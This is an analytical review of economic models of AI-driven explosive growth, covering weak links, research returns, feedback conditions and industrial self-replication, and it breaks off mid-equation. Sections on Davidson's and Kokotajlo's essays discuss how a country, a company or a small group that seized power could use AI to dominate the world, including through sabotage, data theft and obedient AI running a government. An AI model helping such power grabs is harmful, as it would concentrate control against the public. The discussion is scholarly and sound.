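Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how weak links have shaped American growth. In their model, either people or machines can do any given task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only later, as machines keep improving. Within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's.

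Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines and people improving exactly as they did. On their account, most growth has come from automating new tasks. Reinvestment is therefore less likely to produce runaway growth if it mainly buys more compute for tasks AI can already do.

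The calculation requires a record of which tasks firms automated each year, and nobody kept one. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to reconstruct it, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that firms automated the tasks at which labour was unusually expensive. They warn in the March 2026 draft that its numbers may change.

They simulate a future economy in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in private business as a whole, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth runs away and income becomes infinite around 2060.

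The best-known quantitative version of the weak-link argument includes runaway growth, at least in its fast case, but weak links delay it until the last of them are gone. In that case, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. This is a personal forecast, but it shows that the disagreement is about the pace of automation, which matters at least as much as the elasticity.

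### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report and judged growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. (He is not Chad Jones, with whom he has written about AI and growth.) His favourite example is farming. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, but agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. As corn gets cheaper, people spend more of their money on things that are still hard to produce.

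He also argues that automating a task may not be enough. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and the added traffic might slow the trip. This objection applies even if every task is automated. The claim that α rises to 1 assumes that twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much of what people want, which may be false for travel or healing a broken bone until someone invents a better method.

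In the exchange that followed, Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that output would quadruple with an elasticity of two-thirds, as in the last row of the table above. The same formula gives Jones's figure when the elasticity is about 0.37. Both calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would at least double for any elasticity.

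A fourfold rise in output allows about five years of growth at 30 percent a year, and a 50 percent rise allows about a year and a half. A century of growth at that rate would make people 250 billion times richer, and Jones found a decade of it more plausible than a sustained period.

Davidson also suggested a route to fast growth that needs few new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the world average, and raising everyone to that level over 18 years would mean growth of 30 percent a year. Jones answered that poor countries mostly fail to use technologies that already exist, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those problems. This seems right but incomplete. Davidson pointed out that skilled migrants often earn high salaries in poor countries, which suggests that a shortage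 of skills is also part of the problem.

Davidson's report had also noted that growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, had some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth and could just as well be infinite. Davidson accepted that the argument was weaker than he had believed, but still thought it was a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth without considering it.

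Jones's remaining objections concern speed. A thousandfold rise in living standards would require replacing most equipment and infrastructure, which is the source of GATE's adjustment costs. Owners of the old equipment and workers with outdated skills would resist. Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth significantly, but doubted that it could do so everywhere forever.

### Research that gets harder

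The other main obstacle is diminishing returns to research, which the models represent as β. Each idea can only be found once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as deleting duplicate text from training data and choosing a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

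Research can have weak links too. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing cost is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two initially cost the same, even an infinite improvement in that one only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses chips at 50 percent of their potential can become at most twice as efficient.

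Diminishing returns and weak links reinforce each other. Growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model runs away only if α is above 0.68, given Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the returns to research. In the two-task economy, α starts at 0.5 and falls further below that threshold with every purchase of compute.

Reinvestment could ease one kind of research difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms are useless without more compute, so AI could design brilliant algorithms and make little progress until money from AI paid for the hardware. Another explanation for the evidence is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing.

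Money helps less when an experiment takes a long time. Benjamin Jones remarks that if an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, everyone would have to wait for the collider.

### Land, energy and permission to build

Reinvestment cannot increase the supply of land. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, however, fixed inputs such as land could receive almost a third of income without preventing runaway growth, because α would still be above the threshold of 0.68. In Trammell and Korinek's example, land and natural resources received only 5 percent of income.

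The objection is stronger if the elasticity of substitution between land and all other inputs is low. Suppose it is two-thirds. As reinvestment multiplies the other inputs, land becomes relatively scarcer and its share of income rises. Starting from 5 percent, the share passes 32 percent when the other inputs have grown about 80-fold. On these numbers, fixed inputs end runaway growth, but only after output has grown about 40-fold, or more if technology has also improved.

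Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion. They consider nine arguments against growth of more than 30 percent a year. They find that arguments from physical limits and fixed inputs usually don't show how much growth could accelerate before the limits mattered. But they name land, energy and capital among the inputs that might accumulate too slowly, and count this as a reason not to be confident.

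They are less worried about delays in investment. In one version of their model, investment takes several years to produce AI workers, and this only slightly lowers the predicted growth rate. But that result is for fast, steady growth. Delays matter much more to a prediction of infinite output by some date, because that requires each round of reinvestment to take less time than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously, because governments could limit both the development of AI and its use. But they doubt that governments could keep growth down for long without lasting global coordination, because defecting would be so profitable and the cost of training AI falls so quickly. Local opposition might do more than they expected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three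 months of 2026 after nearby residents protested. If permission to build stays scarce, it limits the loop in the same way as land.

All these conclusions concern AI that can replace people in most or all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that such AI would probably make growth explosive, while Jones and Tonetti mostly dispute how soon the economy will have it, so both pairs could be right.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

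Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback in AI research is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
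- the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. This means that 1 percent more research effort improves algorithms by 1 percent, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. For that gain to raise research effort by another 1 percent, a full point on the index must raise effort by about 15 percent.

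They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies found no clear effect of AI on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

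Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also covers only tasks that people do, and research needs other inputs too, so the effect on total research effort is smaller. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the effect rose linearly from zero, it would have reached about 17 percent by the end, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The next table shows its value under each of four estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the other numbers unchanged.

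| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving faster than that, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

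Cunningham and colleagues leave reinvestment out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research. Including those loops would require five more elasticities, such as the effect of capability on output and the effect of extra compute on algorithmic progress. The evidence for most of these is thin.

Economic loops can only add to the feedback, so the total may be sufficient even if research alone falls short. At 9 percent per ECI point, the research loop contributes about 0.56, and their fuller condition requires a total of 1. They assume that training compute raises capability as much as better algorithms do, so spending on training compute could supply the rest if each ECI point increased the available money by a little under 7 percent.

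World output shows no sign of responding that strongly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An AI company's budget might respond that strongly, but such budgets currently depend more on investors' expectations than on revenue.

### Automating tasks faster than they become bottlenecks

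Davidson and colleagues' 2026 paper has a reply to the weak-link argument: bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Output in the two-task economy could never exceed 4 because AI's share of tasks never changed. If people can move to the tasks that remain, the largest possible output is proportional to

(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Halving the human-only share raises this ceiling eightfold if σ is two-thirds, and fourfold if it is a half.

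Tadepalli derives an exact condition of this kind for AI research. Let μ (mu) be the percentage by which the human-only share shrinks when AI technology improves by 1 percent. Bottlenecks do not stop the acceleration if

μ/(1 − σ) > β

The left side of the condition is how fast the ceiling rises, and the right side is how fast research gets harder. With a lower elasticity, AI must take over tasks faster to meet the condition.

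Tadepalli estimates the pace from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on how the work in METR's test tasks is divided between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli finds that the ceiling rises about 3.5 times as fast as the condition requires, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2.

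This makes the weak-link argument look rather unconvincing for AI research, but the result assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero at a steady proportional rate. If the share stopped at some positive level, runaway growth would eventually end. Even so, with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research capacity could grow to about 370 times what people could achieve alone if the human share stayed at 10 percent, and to about 130,000 times if it stayed at 1 percent.

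The estimate is also based on 96 software and research tasks. Fast progress on those is poor evidence of how soon AI could take over work like nursing or construction, which is the kind of work likely to hold back world output.

### What extra compute would add

Tadepalli holds both compute and the number of human researchers fixed, because compute is unlikely to respond on the short timescales that worry people most. Holding them fixed gives a baseline for judging what reinvestment could add.

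With a fixed stock of chips, automating more tasks is not enough for runaway growth, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Tadepalli's other condition is therefore that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the work AI systems can do per chip. The central estimate of this return is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. This condition is the tighter of the two in 80 percent of 200,000 simulations, and both hold in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

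Better efficiency has the same effect as adding AI researchers, and so does buying chips, so reinvestment helps most with the condition that is harder to meet. Suppose the return is only 0.8. Without new chips, progress gradually fades. If the number of chips grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency growth eventually settles at about 40 percent a year. Growth doesn't run away in this case because the chip supply grows at the same rate however much AI earns.

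Reinvestment creates a feedback loop only if AI output pays for the chips. If AI earns a share f of world income and compute grows in proportion to output, the return that efficiency improvements need for runaway growth falls from 1 to 1 − f. In Tadepalli's simulations, the return is above 1 in 56 percent of cases. If AI earned 5 percent of income, the threshold would be 0.95, and the published range implies that about 61 percent of cases would exceed it. With a 20 percent share, the threshold would be 0.8, and about 75 percent would exceed it.

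The gains from reinvestment arrive only as fast as manufacturers can build chips, so over a year or two it probably adds little to what software can do alone. Over a decade, reinvestment could sustain an acceleration that would otherwise fade, unless weak links elsewhere in the economy shrink AI's share of income first.

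## The case that one country or company could outgrow the rest

If growth accelerates, it may change how countries compare as well as how rich they become. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers how the country that leads in AI might produce more than 99 percent of world output. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to cover the automation of both cognitive and physical work. Davidson wrote the essay for Forethought and calls it speculative and tentative.

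His interest is in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the whole world. A country that simply outgrew the others might get one without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. Davidson sets military questions aside, which is a large omission, because nuclear weapons let small economies deter big ones. (The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's.)

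### A lead that widens by itself

Countries that share one exponential growth rate keep their relative sizes, but on a shared runaway path the larger country pulls ahead. Davidson assumes that AGI would put countries on such a path, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. He illustrates the consequence with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k·Y, where Y is current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries have no contact, start with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4, and both have a k of 1.

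| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.2 | 98% |

If one unit of time is 20 years, the countries start out growing at 3 and 2 percent a year, and the table covers 33 years. The larger country gains 9 percentage points in the first 20 years and 29 in the next 13. The smaller country's output still nearly triples over the whole period.

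The lead widens as growth speeds up because the smaller country follows the same path as the larger one with a fixed delay, so the ratio between their economies is the factor by which the leader grew during that delay. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 percent a year. The next table shows how much an economy grows in 14 years at different growth rates.

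| Output doubles every | Leader's output as a multiple of the other's | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 73% |
| 5 years | 7 | 87% |
| 2 years | 128 | 99% |
| 1 year | 16,000 | more than 99.9% |

So the argument requires output to double every couple of years or faster while the delay stays at 14 years, but it doesn't require growth to become infinite. Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

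It also requires the two countries to have the same k. In practice, k would depend partly on how much of its output a country reinvests. If the smaller country had a k of 1.5, it would keep its 40 percent share for as long as growth lasted, and with a higher k it would eventually overtake the larger one.

### Trade, and the need for half of world output

Countries trade, so a country's growth doesn't depend only on its own output. Davidson therefore models larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, as growing faster. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, it would fall behind. With k = 1, its share would fall to about 1 percent by t = 1.3.

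A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter to a majority by bargaining over trade, because refusing to trade would shrink its share, and other countries would know that. The United States has also not gained a majority through trade in the past hundred years.

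He thinks a lead in AI might let one country outgrow the rest. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its ratio to the rest would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it about 70 percent of world output. The same gain would give China two-thirds. Britain's rise is a single precedent that took four centuries, so it shows little more than that such a rise is possible.

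An alliance of the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia might already have a majority of world output, with about 50.5 percent by Davidson's rounded figures. In his equation, though, a bloc that starts with 51 percent has to grow almost 200-fold before it holds 90 percent, compared with 16-fold for one that starts with 60 percent. Growth would have to keep accelerating all that time, and no member could leave.

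### No country makes everything it needs

Davidson's equation treats output as a single good, but growth depends on many different products, and no country makes them all. Chips are the clearest case. An American chip industry cut off from the rest of the world would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Davidson replies that this would make a break in trade damaging but wouldn't prevent one. Suppose a country with more than half of world output suddenly stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. Each country's share is unchanged, so the leader is still on course to outgrow the others. It could use that prospect to negotiate a deal that spares everyone the loss and still lets it pull ahead. Or it could withdraw gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible. Its output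 would then grow more slowly for a while but never fall.

He also expects a very fast-growing economy to recover quickly. A country that lost two-thirds of its output would recover in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. These times assume that the loss doesn't affect the growth rate. But in Davidson's equation the growth rate depends on the economy's size, so cutting every country's output to a third would triple the time the leader still needed to reach any given share.

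The assumption of equal losses is less plausible. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, the rest of the world would have the larger output unless it lost at least half of its own. It might well lose less, since the other countries could keep trading with each other and would still have ASML.

### Copying shortens the lead

Davidson is much less sure of his answer to another objection, that countries that are behind can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy it, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century, partly by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance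 rose with thinking time, made similar systems much easier to build.

A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest would have to block many of its own companies' sales abroad. When an American company sells a robot abroad, it earns the price of the robot, but the buyer's country also learns something about building robots. If American companies acted as one, they could charge for that knowledge. Because they compete, they wouldn't, so their government would have to ban many sales that make the country richer but reduce its future share of world output. Many Americans would also object to excluding fellow democracies from trade and making everyone poorer, including themselves.

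Davidson expects a lot of copying by default because AI labour is most valuable when combined with things spread around the world, such as factories, raw materials and manual workers. He imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. But an American monopolist might take most of them, and American companies might eventually buy up the factories.

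Copying the leader helps less the longer it takes and the faster the leader grows. If two otherwise equal economies are a year apart, the leader is twice as large when output doubles yearly and about 4,000 times as large when it doubles monthly. Copying would have to speed up along with growth to keep the gap small.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that rivals could catch up by copying the leader's technology. In comments on Davidson's essay, he argued that however fast AI systems had designed a product, people would still take months or years to reverse-engineer it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because no human employees would know the important secrets. Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier argued from historical cases that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump in technology.

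Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as invention, since the copier also has AI and starts with extra clues. He was assuming that the countries behind had AI nearly as good as the leader's or could buy access to it, while Kokotajlo assumed they had neither. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month delay might be like facing a thousand times as many researchers who were also faster and much smarter. He accepted that Germany might be unable to catch up using Chinese AI that was six months behind, at least until progress in AI software slowed.

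Kokotajlo compared a six-month lead, in a world changing 100 times faster than today's, to a 50-year lead in military technology. A 50-year lead would make less difference to the size of an economy. At 3 percent a year, 50 years of growth multiplies output by about 4.4. That would raise a country's share of world output from 25 percent to 59 percent, just past Davidson's threshold, but a country with 1 percent would reach only about 4 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even Israel could outgrow the world with such a lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. By this arithmetic, Israel would also have to keep other countries from catching up, which he expects a country with far better AI to manage.

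### Why a winning bloc might hold together

The essay's last objection is that a winning bloc would set a dangerous precedent. In an economy controlled equally by 100 people, if 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

Davidson suggests they might go ahead anyway, either accepting the risk, as people who stage coups do, or using AI to make binding promises never to split. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc without giving any part of it a reason to break away, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from seceding.

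He concludes that a leading country, or a bloc with more than half of world output, probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. A small group that had seized power in the United States might, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

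A country could also outgrow the rest by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have nearly all the energy in the solar system. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, their shares would stay the same, but a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the solar system, and the others could not undo that later by catching up in technology. A country with 60 percent could take nearly everything if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage, but Davidson leaves open how large that advantage would be.

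### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the rest and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get ahead by being the first to automate AI research, then secure its lead by buying most of the world's AI compute. Its better demonstrations would attract more investment, and its better algorithms would let it get more out of each chip than its rivals could. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors.

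Davidson imagines such a monopoly lasting months or years while the company fought antitrust cases and made the government depend on its services. Because AI would by then do far more thinking than people, the company would control almost all the world's cognitive labour. But to produce more than half of world output, it would also need factories, machines and other physical capital. Davidson puts the world's stock of such capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output, so spending $1 trillion a year would buy very little of it.

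So the company's capital would have to reproduce itself. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before somebody else matches its AI. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time. The table extends this calculation to other starting amounts and doubling times, with the rest of the world's capital fixed at $400 trillion.

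| Physical capital at the start | Monopoly needed if capital doubles every month | Every three months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 11 months | 2.7 years | 11 years |
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 2.2 years | 9 years |
| $10 trillion | 5 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting amount. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and he would bet against monthly doubling at that stage. He later decided that the nine months should start only after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. The company would by then have much better AI and more time to experiment with robots, which makes fast doubling more plausible.

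In the comments, Davidson described what might be the most plausible version, in which a company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at one month, six doublings would bring the company's capital to $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the world's stock. To overtake the rest of the world within six months, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail to do this, though he was less confident than before.

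A company is better able than a country to refuse sales that would give its technology away. But governments would have strong reasons to stop a company from outgrowing the rest, because it could turn that much industry into military power.

### A sector that reinvests everything

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), has studied how fast automated industry could reproduce itself. In the second part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he imagines investors who put a fixed share of the economy's output every year into a fully automated sector, where robots and factories build more robots and factories. The sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, grows like this:

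dK/dt = gK + sY

Here g is the rate at which the sector can reproduce itself, s is the share of output that investors put in, and Y is the output of the rest of the economy, which stays constant. If the sector starts from nothing, its capital at time t is:

K(t) = (sY/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)

Dividing the first equation by K gives a growth rate of g + sY/K. The second term is the contribution of outside money. It shrinks towards zero as K grows, because investors put in the same amount every year, so the growth rate approaches g. A bigger investment makes the sector larger at every date but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate.

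In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses American government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate g, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With today's production methods, g is about 60 percent a year, compounded continuously, so the sector's capital doubles about every 14 months.

The next table uses that rate and assumes that producing a dollar of output a year takes three dollars of capital.

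| Share of output that investors put in each year | Years until the sector's output equals the rest of the economy's |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

Binder's own figures are about five years if 13 percent of output is invested and about twelve years if 0.1 percent is. The United States already puts about 13 percent of its output into buildings, equipment and housing, and he treats that as a rough upper limit because most of the rest of the economy makes things an automated sector couldn't use. With American output at about $25 trillion, 0.1 percent is $25 billion a year. A large company could find that much money, but it would have to protect its lead for more than a decade.

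Growth in this model is steady, so leads don't widen by themselves as they do in Davidson's equation. If two investors start at the same time and one invests ten times as much, that investor always has ten times as much capital as the other. An earlier start also gives a lead of a fixed multiple. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production.

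Economies that reinvest more of their output outgrow those that reinvest less. By Binder's estimate, an automated economy that reinvests everything doubles every year, while one that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. After ten years, the first has grown about 1,000-fold and the second 64-fold. He expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make. He also thinks restraint by one country would be unstable, because a country that allowed robots would soon have a vastly larger industrial base than one that banned them.

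Binder also models the American economy as 71 linked industries, and finds that saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery and other capital goods can expand only so fast. On the other hand, most of America's existing capital is in areas such as housing, shops and health care, which do little to help build factories, so Davidson's $400 trillion is probably too high a target for the company. If only a quarter of the world's capital were useful for further growth, the company would need two fewer doublings.

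These calculations assume AI that can run every machine in the economy, and Binder's simple model leaves out rivals bidding for the same equipment. One reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, thought it showed that such an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

### Selling products and keeping the best technology

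Kokotajlo's plan for a company resembles Binder's model, except that the money comes from customers instead of investors. The company sells drugs, films, software and consulting, and spends the money on raw materials and human labour. It uses these to build robots and factories, which it keeps. Once the robots and factories can reproduce quickly without outside help, the company outgrows everyone else and no longer needs income from sales.

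This partly answers critics of Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, who had said that a company hoarding its technology would earn less than companies that sold theirs, and so would fall behind in compute. He replied then that investors could support such a company for several years. In the later version, the company earns its own money but never sells anything that would let a customer compete with it. Davidson pointed out that other people's money could still buy advanced AI and robots. Kokotajlo answered that the company would keep its best systems and sell the second-best, and that anything available elsewhere would be much worse.

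Davidson's main doubt was about suppliers. Working with ASML would be much faster than replacing it, so ASML could demand a large part of the profits. If the leading company refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the company could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought theft would fail because the important knowledge is on offline machines and in people's heads. Going to the suppliers would delay the company by months, since ASML had built up its factories from many years of the suppliers' output. Governments could also tax whatever the company produced on their soil.

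Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the company might prevent anyone else from building comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage. ASML would then have no other company to wait for. Davidson was still unsure how far AI could improve its own software, how quickly robots could then build more robots, how long the monopoly would last, and how much of the gains suppliers could keep.

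In the same exchange, Davidson questioned the argument about countries, asking why the winners would be all the companies in one country if no single company outgrows the world. An American AI company would often gain more from working with ASML or the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC than with another American firm. He concluded that the gains would stay in the United States only if the government restricted trade enough.

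## Competing AI firms: when reinvestment widens a lead and when growth is shared

Davidson's company could outgrow the world only if nobody matched its AI for months or years, and he assumes this monopoly in his calculation. Whether a firm could gain one by reinvesting depends on its rivals, which also buy compute. The model by Cunningham and colleagues is a starting point because its output can be the revenue of a single AI firm.

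### One firm's loop

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds up the strengths of several loops. In the table, C is the capability of the firm's AI, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and Ȧ is the rate at which A increases. Y is revenue, which pays for training compute (T), data (D), compute for experiments (E) and compute for running AI researchers (K). The elasticity ε(Y, C) is the percentage by which Y rises when C rises by 1 percent, and the other pairs work the same way.

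| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Research | ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |
| Money for training | ε(Y, C) · [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)] |
| Money for research | ε(Y, C) · ε(C, A) · [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A)) |

Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1. The research loop works without extra money, while the other two depend on revenue. Dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) accounts for research getting harder as algorithms improve.

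A firm has the most control over ε(Y, C), which appears in both loops that involve money. It can change its prices or build products that make better use of its AI. If Y is the firm's whole budget, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, the firm can persuade investors that a better model deserves more funding. It has much less control over how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, or how quickly good ideas run out.

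The condition assumes that 1 percent more revenue lets the firm add compute 1 percent faster. That is reasonable for a firm too small to affect the price of chips, but less so for the whole industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition between AI developers, reports that Nvidia controlled an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. When every AI firm bids for the same chips, some of the money goes to the supplier's profit instead of to more chips.

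Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes 9 percent more research effort, so each point would have to raise revenue by a little under 7 percent if money bought only training compute. But money also buys research compute, and if compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, about 4 percent is enough. That looks low for a fast-growing company, but only revenue growth caused by better AI counts, and rivals are usually improving at the same time.

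### What rivals do to revenue

Suppose two equally good firms split a market evenly, and a lead of one index point would give either firm 55 percent. A firm that gains a point alone earns 10 percent more. If both gain a point, each still has half the market, and its revenue grows only as much as the market does. So one firm might meet the condition by taking customers from the other, even though the industry as a whole does not.

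This can't last, because a firm with half the market can only double its revenue by taking the other half. The world's AI compute has recently doubled every seven months, so doubling revenue would match seven months of that growth.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this kind of rivalry between AI providers. Customers care how good an AI model is compared with the alternatives, so each firm's progress reduces the value of its rivals' existing models. Even the leader's model loses value quickly if the leader stops improving it. Zhang and Zhang call the investment a firm needs just to keep its position an "innovation tax".

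In the constant-returns case of the one-equation model, this tax would work like faster depreciation. If rivals' progress raised depreciation from 20 to 30 percent a year, a firm that reinvests half its revenue would shrink by 5 percent a year instead of growing by 5 percent. A firm that reinvests 80 percent would still grow by 10 percent a year.

*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, identifies two effects of competition between developers. First, they share the market, so each has less to gain. This slows a firm's reinvestment loop but doesn't weaken it, because 1 percent more capability can still raise revenue by the same percentage as it would without competition. The savings rate drops out of the condition for runaway growth in a whole economy for the same reason. Second, competition can lower that percentage increase in revenue, which does weaken the loop.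 In the same model, a market too small to support two developers ends up with one. A dominant developer with concentrated profits also has a stronger incentive to expand its compute.

### A two-firm example

A made-up example, not taken from any published model, helps separate the causes of a widening lead. It first assumes constant returns, so neither firm's growth accelerates. As before, a firm that reinvests 80 percent of its revenue grows at 20 percent a year, and one that reinvests 50 percent grows at 5 percent. The faster firm's lead therefore doubles about every 4.6 years. The slower firm could stop the lead from widening by reinvesting the same share of its revenue as its rival.

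Now suppose that both firms invest equally hard, but growth depends on size:

growth rate of firm i = k · Y_i^(θ(1−σ)) · Y_total^(θσ)

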